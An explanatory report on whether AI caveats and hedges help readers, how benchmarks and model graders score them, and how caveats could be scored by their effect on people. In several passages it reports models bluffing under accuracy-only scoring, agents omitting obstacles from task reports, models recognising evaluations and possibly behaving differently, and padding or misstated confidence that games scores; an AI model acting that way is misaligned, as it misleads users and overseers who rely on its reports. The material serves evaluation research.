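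Users who wanted to check an answer often had little information to help them. Answers referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of qualifying pairs but included a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because a reviewer who checked a small sample of the flagged answers found that only about two-thirds were correctly flagged. The logs may also omit links that users saw on screen.

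#### Why the logs can't show that caveats work

Models don't add caveats at random. They may add more when a question is hard, and people may ask more follow-up questions about hard topics whether or not the answer contains a caveat. Adjusting for the opening topic only partly corrects for this difference in difficulty. Some people who challenged an answer that contained a disclaimer may have objected to the disclaimer itself, or found the answer too cautious to be useful.

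The logs also don't record whether anyone read the caveat. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after a hedged answer may have noticed the hedge or doubted the claim for other reasons.

Biswas and Lin's data also don't show whether users check an answer outside the chat. If the person with the sore back reads the caveat about paracetamol, asks a pharmacist and never returns to the chat, the data exclude the answer because there is no next message. If the person returns and asks about something else, that message could count as accepting. The most successful caveats could therefore be missing from the data or look like failures.

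The labels are also imperfect. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many cases the language model missed. The search for hedges was less accurate, at 72% in a sample of about 20. Such errors could make a real association look weaker than it is.

These limits may explain why hedges seem to matter less in the logs than in Kim's experiment. People in the experiment reported more web searches after hedged answers, and the logs don't include such searches. Users may also have stopped treating hedges as a reason to check because they see them so often, at least in some products. Biswas and Lin detected hedges in 62% of Grok's answers.

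The larger ratios for disclaimers are compatible with the experiments in which a general notice had no effect, because those experiments assigned the notice at random, while the logs compare different answers to different questions. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right, so even if disclaimers caused people to scrutinize answers more, that would not show that people were relying on them more appropriately.

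### Useful advice that people didn't use

An experiment with a known right answer can test whether people use what a model tells them. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes one by Bean and colleagues (2026), who gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. People who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate course of action, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. The models did well on the same scenarios when tested alone.

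Bean and colleagues traced the gap to two problems. People and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. When information was incomplete, a relevant condition may never have appeared in the conversation. When people had trouble using suggestions, the model could have named the condition and the person still left it out of their final answer. Only the second problem shows that readers can fail to use content on the screen, and the overall scores combine the two. To separate them, a researcher has to check whether each transcript mentions a relevant condition and whether that person's final answer includes it.

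Even people with medical training may not do as well with a model as the model does alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly on its own.

Readers may be more likely to miss caveats than diagnoses. Bean's participants had to name a condition, so they had a reason to look for one in the model's replies. Someone who asks how much paracetamol to take is looking for a dose and can stop reading once they find it.

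## How do current evaluations treat hedges?

Most evaluations of AI answers involve no readers. A person or, more often, another language model grades the text, and how a hedge is scored depends on the kind of test. Factual tests mostly ignore hedges. Rubrics can score by presence, giving points because a caveat appears in the text. Faithfulness metrics compare the strength of a hedge with the model's own confidence. Disclosure tests check whether an AI agent's report mentions a problem the evaluator already knows about.

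### Right, wrong or declined

OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) count a hedged answer as correct if it includes the whole right answer and nothing false. They count a false statement as incorrect even if it starts with "although I'm not sure, I think".

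*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions and clarified these rules. One example question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The grader marks "Most people would say Malia and Sasha" correct even if the model adds that it would have to double-check. It marks an answer incorrect if the model says one child may be called James and advises the user to confirm this. If an answer offers several possible pairs of names without choosing one, the grader records it as not attempted, so listing guesses earns no credit.

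Once a model commits to an answer, its hedges don't affect the grade. Ignoring hedges makes sense when testing what a model knows. But an answer that gives the wrong drug dose gets the same grade whether or not it advises the reader to check the dose, even though that advice gives the reader a chance to catch the mistake.

Graders differ on whether a hedged answer counts as an attempt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to ignore linguistic cues and count even a random guess as an attempt. In *Cortex* (2026), the "not attempted" grade also covers uncertainty and answers too vague to make a factual claim. "I'm not sure, but maybe 1896" is therefore an attempt under the first set of instructions but might not be under the second.

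The labels can also be misleading. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions that a model did not attempt, and Haas and colleagues label the same figure "Hedged". They report 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, which is the share of questions it declined to answer and does not count answers qualified with words like "probably".

#### Why guessing pays

The usual headline score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Declining to answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such scores teaches them to bluff. Better models won't remove this incentive because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points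 out, some questions have no answer that a model could find.

SimpleQA's main score, F1, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (questions asked + questions attempted)

A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 28% should therefore guess even when it is only 15% sure. The results that Haas and colleagues report for two older models show how much the choice of score matters:

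| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | 62.6% | 16.3% |
| Declined | 3.0% | 64.5% |
| F1 | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Right minus wrong | −28.2 | +2.9 |

GPT-4o gave almost four times as many wrong answers but had the higher F1 score. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting such a penalty in the question itself. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of:

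*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tested a simple way to reduce errors. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the scoring subtracted a point for each error.

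Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will take it into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording of the instruction rather than the threshold. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more questions as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

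When a model often hedges or declines to answer, an evaluator can't assume that it is weighing its confidence against the consequences of an error.

Even under a well-chosen penalty, a model that is 60% sure of an answer has the same expected loss whether it writes "I think" or states the answer flatly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess".

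### Points for a caveat

Rubrics can reward the caveat itself. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in health conversations. Emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty are two of its seven themes. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets:

score = points from criteria met / total positive points available

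Suppose the rubric for the sore-back question offers 20 positive points, and an invented criterion gives 5 of them if the answer "advises checking the paracetamol limit with a pharmacist". An answer that meets every other criterion would score 75% without this advice and 100% with it. The advice would earn the same 5 points whether it came right after the dose or six paragraphs later.

A caveat's position affects the score only if the criterion mentions it, for example by requiring the advice "in the same sentence as the dose". That would be a better criterion, because Frantz found that more people read safety information when it is in a product's directions. But it would still reward the caveat's placement on the assumption that readers respond to it.

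If a rubric doesn't penalize needless caveats, a model can add several to raise the chance that one matches a criterion. The extra text may do harm, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A rubric's author can prevent this padding by subtracting points for disclaimers that don't apply to the question.

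Rubrics don't always favour caution. Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, they found that only WildBench made some allowance for uncertainty. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but they note that admitting ignorance may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination.

The studies that counted medical caveats in effect used a rubric with a single criterion, and two readers could still disagree about whether an answer met it.

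### Does the hedge match the model's confidence?

A test that gave credit for every hedge would favour a model that hedged everything. Yona and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They compare how sure an answer sounds with how sure the model is:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

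Decisiveness is how likely a claim sounds from its wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model estimates it. Confidence comes from generating further answers to the same question, as Liu and Cohan did:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / new answers)

Suppose a model's answer is that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932, and 5 of 20 new answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.75. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.75, the claim gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Without the hedge, its decisiveness would be 1 and its faithfulness 0.75.

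A model that is usually confident could score well on this measure without ever hedging, so Yona and colleagues also use a summary score, cMFG, which gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on cMFG, because its decisiveness is always 1 and the average gap between 1 and confidence levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.5.

The formula doesn't consider whether the claim is true. If a model tells someone who weighs 45 kg that they can take 4 grams of paracetamol, and repeats this in all 20 new answers, its confidence is 1 and the flat statement gets full marks. "Probably 4 grams" would score lower, even though the hedge might make the reader check.

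#### Whose reading counts?

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, criticise how Yona and colleagues estimated decisiveness. Yona's team validated their method against people's ratings of only 18 phrases, such as "highly likely", which leaves out many of the ways models express doubt.

Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings from crowdworkers, who scored from 0 to 100 how confident each of 10,000 model-written expressions sounded. They then trained a small model to predict such ratings. Its root-mean-square error on their test set was about 7 points, compared with 17 when GPT-5 applied the earlier method.

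That test set makes readers look more alike than they are. Before building it, Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as those that gave full confidence to an outright refusal. But others probably reflected real differences in how people understand hedges, and caveats also have to work for readers who understand them differently from the average.

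Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with how often the answers were right, rather than with the model's own confidence. Instructing GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure reduced its calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.48 to 0.34. Unlike the faithfulness formula, this comparison would detect a model that sounds sure but is consistently wrong.

Liu and Cohan's main measure is whether a model attaches a stable level of confidence to each hedge, regardless of what the hedge means to people. They give the example of a model that consistently says "perhaps" when its confidence is high. This model would score well, but its readers would doubt the claims it was surest of. Liu and Cohan proposed the measure only to test whether models had a consistent scale of their own, not as a standard for helping readers.

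A developer can use any of these metrics to check whether a model's wording carries information. That information is useful only if someone reads the wording, but a model can score well even if nobody does.

### Does an agent report what went wrong?

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing a program, and then report what they did. If a file was missing and the agent worked from a guess about its contents, the report needs a claim-specific caveat. An evaluator can test for this by removing the file on purpose:

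disclosure rate = reports that mention the obstacle / runs in which it blocked the work

If a missing file blocks the work in 80 runs and the agent mentions it in 60 reports, the disclosure rate is 75%.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports tests of whether models mention obstacles such as a missing file. In two of the tests, the new models left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

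Disclosure tests have an advantage over tests that examine only the answer, because the evaluator knows what the report should contain and can detect a missing caveat. But they need to include runs in which nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, an agent that ended every report with "some files may have been missing" could get a perfect score from a lenient grader.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside evidence that the model sometimes recognises evaluations. Even in a realistic test, an obstacle mentioned in the fortieth line of a report counts as disclosed, although the person who assigned the task may read only the first line, where the agent says the task is finished.

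### Do model graders mark hedged answers down?

A fair scoring rule won't help if the grader dislikes hedges. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers took answers that people had already judged right or wrong and had GPT-4o add phrases of doubt without changing the facts. Five language models then graded both versions, with the correct answer in front of them. These are the shares of 844 right answers from GPT-4 that each grader accepted:

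| Grader | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6% compared with 82.1%). At these rates, a model that got 80 of 100 questions right would score about 78% if it never hedged and 61% if it always did.

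Hedges barely affected human graders, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", are close to refusals, which may partly explain why some models rejected the answers. The human graders evidently ignored these phrases and judged the answer that followed.

Hedges also swayed graders choosing between two answers, in one case enough to reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time when neither hedged, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. Developers often use such comparisons to rank models and sometimes to train them, so a biased grader could teach a model to drop hedges that readers need.

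Newer graders seem to do better on short factual answers, at least when their instructions cover hedging. Moon gave a 2025 model, Qwen3-30B, SimpleQA-style instructions, and its grades agreed with carefully checked labels for 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies. A simpler program, which searched for matching answers and set refusal phrases, agreed for 83.8%. But Moon did not report agreement separately for hedged replies, so the newer grader could still be biased against them.

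In 2025, Haas and colleagues had a grader score the same answers ten times under the original SimpleQA instructions. Soft refusals and hedges were among the answers it graded least consistently, and they rewrote the instructions partly for that reason. The 2024 experiment suggests that better instructions help but don't fully solve the problem, since several prompting methods reduced the bias without eliminating it.

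These results don't show how current graders choose between two answers, and it was in that task that hedges reversed a ranking in 2024. An evaluator can check this by having the grader score each answer with and without its hedges and counting how often the verdict changes.

### What developers ask for

Developers' guidance is more demanding than most of these tests. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its first version (2024) ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 version advises models to mention uncertainty mainly when it would or should influence what the user does, and discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers.

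In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the things that make an answer less useful. Anthropic also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Neither company wants a caveat in every answer, so an evaluation that gives points for any caveat conflicts with their guidance.

SimpleQA's grades merge OpenAI's top two outcomes into "correct" and its bottom two into "incorrect". An evaluator could instead give each of the five outcomes its own score. These values are invented:

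| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 |

Under this rule, a model should answer plainly when it is more than 62.5% sure, hedge when it is between about 42% and 62.5% sure, and decline to answer below that. Hedging every answer would no longer raise its score, and neither would hiding doubt.

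The thresholds depend on the assumption that a hedge halves the harm of a wrong answer. If readers ignore the hedge, a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a confident one and should also score −1. In that case, the model would always do better to answer plainly or not at all. The right score for a hedged wrong answer therefore depends on how often the hedge stops someone from acting on the mistake, which graders can't determine from the text alone.

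### The same score for different readers

Two versions of the answer about back pain could differ only in where the sentence about asking a pharmacist appears. In one, it comes right after the 4-gram limit. In the other, it comes at the very end, after two general disclaimers. Both versions make the same claims with the same hedges, so a factual test and a faithfulness metric should score them alike. Both contain the advice, so they meet the same rubric criterion unless its author specified a position. If an agent wrote them as reports, both would count as disclosing the problem.

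Strawbridge's participants often stopped reading before reaching critical information that followed a superfluous statement. A reader who weighs 45 kg could likewise stop too early in the second version and take too much paracetamol, yet the evaluator would give both versions the same scores.

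## How could an evaluation score a caveat by its effect on readers?

To find out which version of the answer about back pain protects readers better, an evaluator has to show both to people. Scoring by effect means giving a caveat credit for what it changes in readers' beliefs or actions. The simplest way to measure that is to have one group read the answer with the caveat and a similar group read it without.

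### The with-and-without test

The evaluator assigns readers to the groups at random, so the groups are alike on average. Half of the readers advise a person who weighs 70 kg, for whom the 4-gram limit is right, and the other half advise a person who weighs 45 kg, for whom it may be dangerous. A good caveat should lower belief in the limit for the lighter person and leave it unchanged for the heavier one. Averaging the two cases would combine the caveat's benefit for the lighter person with any harm for the heavier one.

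While people read, the evaluator records whether they check anything, such as by opening a link or searching the web. Afterwards, the evaluator asks what dose they would recommend, how likely they think it is that 4 grams is safe for this person, what they remember of the answer and, finally, whether it contained a warning. Asking about warnings earlier would alert people to a caveat they had missed. Asking how much the caveat influenced them can't replace these questions, because people in Todkar's study reported being influenced by disclaimers they had not seen.

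The group without the caveat matters because some people check answers without being warned. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, many participants who saw no uncertainty marks still checked the answers often because they knew that AI makes mistakes. If 20% of readers look up the dose with the caveat and 15% do without it, the caveat accounts for five percentage points. A third group could see a neutral sentence of the same length instead, since longer answers can make people more confident regardless of content.

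Hastak and Mazis ran a test like this for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising (*The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, 2003). They showed a letter promoting a dietary supplement to 200 supplement users in seven shopping malls. Most also read a booklet of 18 testimonials from satisfied customers. In four of the groups, every page of the booklet had a boxed notice in bold type, such as "You are not likely to have similar results."

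The interviewers began by asking what the booklet communicated. Of the 132 people who had seen a notice, one mentioned it. Only at the end did the interviewers ask whether there had been a disclaimer:

| Notice in the booklet | Said there was a notice | Recalled its message | Thought the product would relieve pain for at least half of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0% | 79.4% |
| Long, with several medical disclaimers | 72.4% | 48.3% | 82.3% |
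| Results may not be similar | 44.1% | 35.3% | 76.5% |
| Based on a few people; similar results unlikely | 45.7% | 34.3% | 71.4% |
| Testimonials do not prove the product works | 29.4% | 26.5% | 67.6% |

None of the notices significantly reduced belief in the product. Belief was highest among people who saw the best-remembered notice and lowest among those who saw the worst-remembered one, so scoring the notices by recall alone would have ranked the wrong one first. That ordering could be due to chance, though. With about 35 people per group, the study could easily have missed a 20-point drop in belief. Also, 80% of the participants were 60 or older.

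### Turning beliefs into a score

Because belief comes in degrees, the evaluator needs a measure that gives partial credit. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does this:

Brier score = average of (belief − truth)²

Belief is the probability that the reader gives to a claim, and truth is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of a wrong claim scores 0.81 on it, and someone who is 40% sure scores 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the value of a caveat is how far it brings the score down:

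gain = Brier score without the caveat − Brier score with the caveat

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and that, without any caveat, readers are 90% sure of each. These are the results if different caveats change their beliefs:

| Readers' belief | Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in every answer (no caveat) | 0.17 | |
| 80% in every answer | 0.16 | +0.01 |
| 60% in every answer | 0.20 | −0.03 |
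| 40% in 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, and 90% in the rest | 0.11 | +0.06 |

A caveat that lowers belief in everything to 60% leaves readers worse off than no caveat, although it makes them more doubtful of all 20 errors. They lose more by doubting the 80 right answers. The reason is easier to see if *b* is a reader's belief in every answer and *r* is the share of answers that are right. The Brier score is then:

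(*b* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The first term is zero when readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy. The second depends only on how often the model is right, and readers can score below it only by telling right answers from wrong ones. In this example the second term is 0.16, so a general notice can lower the score by at most 0.01, by correcting overconfidence. With a model that is right 98% of the time, readers who are 90% sure are already too doubtful. A notice that lowered their confidence to 80% would double the Brier score, from 0.026 to 0.052.

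The Brier score gives a wrong film release date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. An evaluator who cares about harm can give the dose more weight in the average, but should set the weights before seeing the results.

### From flagged errors to caught errors

The chatbot in the fourth row of the table gives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. It attaches caveats to 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. An evaluator who scores caveats by their presence would report that the chatbot flagged 75% of its errors.

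Suppose that 40% of readers notice a caveat, that half of those check the answer, and that every check gives the right result. On average, readers notice the caveat on six of the 15 flagged errors and catch three, or 15% of all 20 errors. They also notice it on four of the ten right answers that carry it and check two needlessly.

Changing the chatbot or the interface gives different results:

| | Errors flagged | Errors caught | Needless checks |
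|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats on 25 answers, 40% of readers register them | 75% | 3 of 20 | 2 |
| Caveats on all 100 answers, 40% register them | 100% | 4 of 20 | 16 |
| Caveats on 25 answers, 80% register them | 75% | 6 of 20 | 4 |

A developer who wanted a higher score by presence would put a caveat on every answer. Even if readers paid as much attention to a caveat on every answer as to one on every fourth, which is unlikely, they would catch only one more error and make 14 more needless checks. Making the existing caveats easier to notice would help readers catch twice as many errors but leave the score by presence unchanged.

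The Brier score shows the same loss. If every reader registered the caveats, the gain would be 0.0625 before rounding. If only 40% did and the rest stayed 90% sure of everything, the gain would be 0.025.

### Judging a text by readers' forecasts

Researchers have already used readers' beliefs to train a model. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. If a doctor reads a model's case notes and forecasts the diagnosis, the wording of the notes counts only for its effect on that forecast.

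Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and had it write many answers to the same request. Another model merged these into one paragraph whose stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim had appeared. They trained Llama on such paragraphs so that it learned to write phrases like "I estimate with 75% confidence". Then they had it write new paragraphs, gave each one to a reader who had to forecast the answer to a related question, and rewarded Llama according to the forecast:

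reward = log(probability that the reader gave to the right answer)

The log reward is −0.22 when a reader gives the right answer a probability of 80%, and −3.0 when the reader gives it 5%. The average reward is highest when the reader's forecasts equal the true probabilities. The Brier score has this property too, but it works better with human readers, because the log reward is minus infinity when someone gives the right answer no chance at all, as people sometimes do. For this reason, Band and colleagues did not use the log reward in their final evaluation.

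Training needs far more forecasts than people could supply, so two models acted as the reader. One picked out the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Band and colleagues also penalised Llama for drifting far from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting quirks in these models.

They then tested the finished model on trivia questions with crowdworkers and with a different simulated reader. Both kinds of reader made better-calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of models trained only to be accurate, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement also held on science questions. The small model's readers were about as well calibrated as GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was right far more often.

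This is the closest existing method to scoring by effect, but it leaves out much of what happens in ordinary use. Band and colleagues told all their readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew. The readers also had to answer a question from the paragraph, which gave them a reason to look for the caveats. Almost every sentence in the model's paragraphs includes a statement of confidence, and someone who only wanted a quick answer might soon start to skip these statements.

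Scoring calibration alone can also reward a useless caveat. Band and colleagues point out that a model whose stated confidence always equalled its average accuracy would have a calibration error of zero. The same is true of the reader in the 100-answer example who is 80% sure of everything. That reader's Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.11 of a reader who can tell some of the wrong answers from the right ones.

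#### Comparing people with and without the advice

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating how unsure a language model is. Such methods are usually developed to help users know when to trust a model, but most of the papers relied on benchmarks and few tested the methods on users. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two papers used, 15 were multiple choice, only two contained realistic questions that people find hard, and none covered decisions where a mistake would do harm.

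They call for studies of human uplift, which compare people who get advice with its uncertainty stated, people who get the same advice without the uncertainty, and people who get no advice. Including the last group can change how a caveat is judged. In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges raised people's accuracy, but only to about the level of people who saw no AI answers.

Devic and colleagues also question whether accurate probabilities are always best to show people. They cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated. This could happen if people give advice too little weight, so that an exaggerated figure changes their judgment about as much as an accurate one should. This is a problem for scoring by effect, because a developer could improve readers' decisions, and therefore the score, by misstating the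 model's confidence.

### Can a model stand in for the reader?

If a language model could stand in for human readers, an evaluator could test thousands of caveats overnight. Models assign hedges much the same probabilities as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "unlikely". They put the same questions to ten models, and seven matched the most common human answers better than a typical person did.

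Those questions were about things nobody could look up, such as whether a stranger's boss has two pets. When Belem and colleagues switched to general knowledge, the models' own knowledge affected their estimates of the speaker's confidence. For the six models that had matched people best, these estimates were on average 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap was much smaller for people.

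This would bias a test of caveats toward overestimating how well a hedge protects people from an error. A simulated reader that has learned the safe dose for someone who weighs 45 kg may treat "probably 4 grams" as more doubtful than a person would. The models in the study are old, but newer ones have learned more facts, so the bias could arise in more cases.

#### Simulated decisions

Predicting whether people will rely on an answer is harder than interpreting a word. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with the results of an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the rest or look up the answer themselves. Depending on the subject, people relied on 83% to 90% of answers that began with strong wording, 50% to 60% with moderate wording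 and 6% to 15% with weak wording. They had little besides the opening to judge by, which probably explains why wording mattered so much more than in the experiments with complete answers.

The best simulated reader was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and one model chose to look up the answer every time. Predicting the differences between subjects matters more for comparing designs, but the best model was off by 8.3 points on those. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would also have been more accurate than the simulation, with an error of 4.6 points.

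Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the best current models may do better. One model they tested put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, although its rates were far from theirs. A simulated reader might therefore help an evaluator discard the weakest wordings before testing the others on people.

#### Readers who never skim

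Simulated people are also too much alike. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments, used repeated samples from one model in place of a group of human respondents and found them "far more homogeneous than any human sample". *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people getting help from an AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and the models often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

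A caveat's score could also depend on which model simulates the reader. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a caveat that works on simulated readers could still fail for those speakers.

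For caveats, the most serious difference between a simulated reader and a human one is that a model processes every word it receives, whereas Strawbridge's participants stopped before they reached the critical information. A simulated reader would probably give similar results for the two versions of the back-pain answer, although the difference between them matters only to people who stop early. Band and colleagues justified their artificial reader on the grounds that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", which is true of extracting a percentage from a paragraph but doesn't account for people who stop reading.

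Researchers can make simulated readers perform more like people. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores science writing by what readers know before and after they read it. A model that simply answered the questions was far more accurate than people and never answered "I don't know". Limiting its memory of the text made it less accurate, and letting it answer "I don't know" and express uncertainty brought its overall results close to those of people. Telling it to play a particular kind of person had little effect. *KnowledgeGain* recommends its simulator only for comparing texts, not for replacing human evaluation.

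An evaluator could adapt this approach by using eye tracking to find where people stop reading, then giving the simulated reader only the text up to that point. Eye tracking would require human participants, but the evaluator could reuse one set of recordings for many wordings in the same layout.

### What advertising regulators look for

Regulators have long had to decide whether a disclaimer works, not just whether it is present. The FTC (1983) wrote in its policy statement on deception that it judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable member of the audience. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message either.

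The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. In interactive media such as social networks, it should also be unavoidable. The FTC gives examples of disclosures that fail:

- one that people see only after they click a link labelled "more", when the endorsement is visible without clicking
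- one that a platform's own disclosure tool shows in small white text on a light background for five seconds
- one that is clear on a computer but not on a phone

The health disclaimer that Google puts behind "Show more" resembles the first of these. The Guides apply to endorsements in advertising, so the resemblance doesn't show that Google has broken a rule. In earlier guidance on online advertising, the FTC (2013) accepted that a small advertisement may sometimes have to link to a disclosure, but asked that the link be obvious and as close as possible to the claim the disclosure qualifies.

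The FTC's standard for testimonials comes closest to scoring by effect. If an advertisement features a customer with unusually good results, the advertiser must disclose what customers can generally expect, and the disclosure must "alter the net impression" so that the advertisement no longer misleads. The FTC tested the notice "Results not typical" and a stronger one, and neither changed people's impression of the testimonials enough. It now considers such notices unlikely to work, but an advertiser can avoid a case if it has reliable tests showing that its notice does. The FTC prefers specific information, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month".

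An evaluator could likewise give "AI can make mistakes" no credit unless the developer produces a test in which the caveat improved readers' judgements.

The FTC often works out what an advertisement implies from the advertisement itself, and looks for outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, when that isn't enough. Its research on disclosures goes back at least to 1979, when it published a study of life insurance costs, according to a list of FTC reports. Some results have been negative, but The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study* reports that strong disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific proof people thought a health claim had.

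Some of this research also measured attention and side effects. In 2014 and 2015, the FTC tracked people's eyes as they looked at web pages on computers and phones. The advertisements had either their original labels or clearer ones. The FTC concluded that changes to wording, position, size and colour can make people much more likely to recognise an advertisement. The study had only 48 participants, according to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. In a survey about health claims for food, the FTC looked for signs that warnings had stopped people from taking in true information and found none, but it had not designed the study to settle the question.

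### Objections to scoring by effect

Reader tests cost much more than automatic grading. Suppose a caveat cuts the share of readers who accept a dangerous dose from 70% to 60%. An experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. No one could run an experiment that size for every answer, but a model tends to reuse the same few kinds of caveat. An evaluator could therefore test typical examples and repeat the test when the wording or the interface changes.

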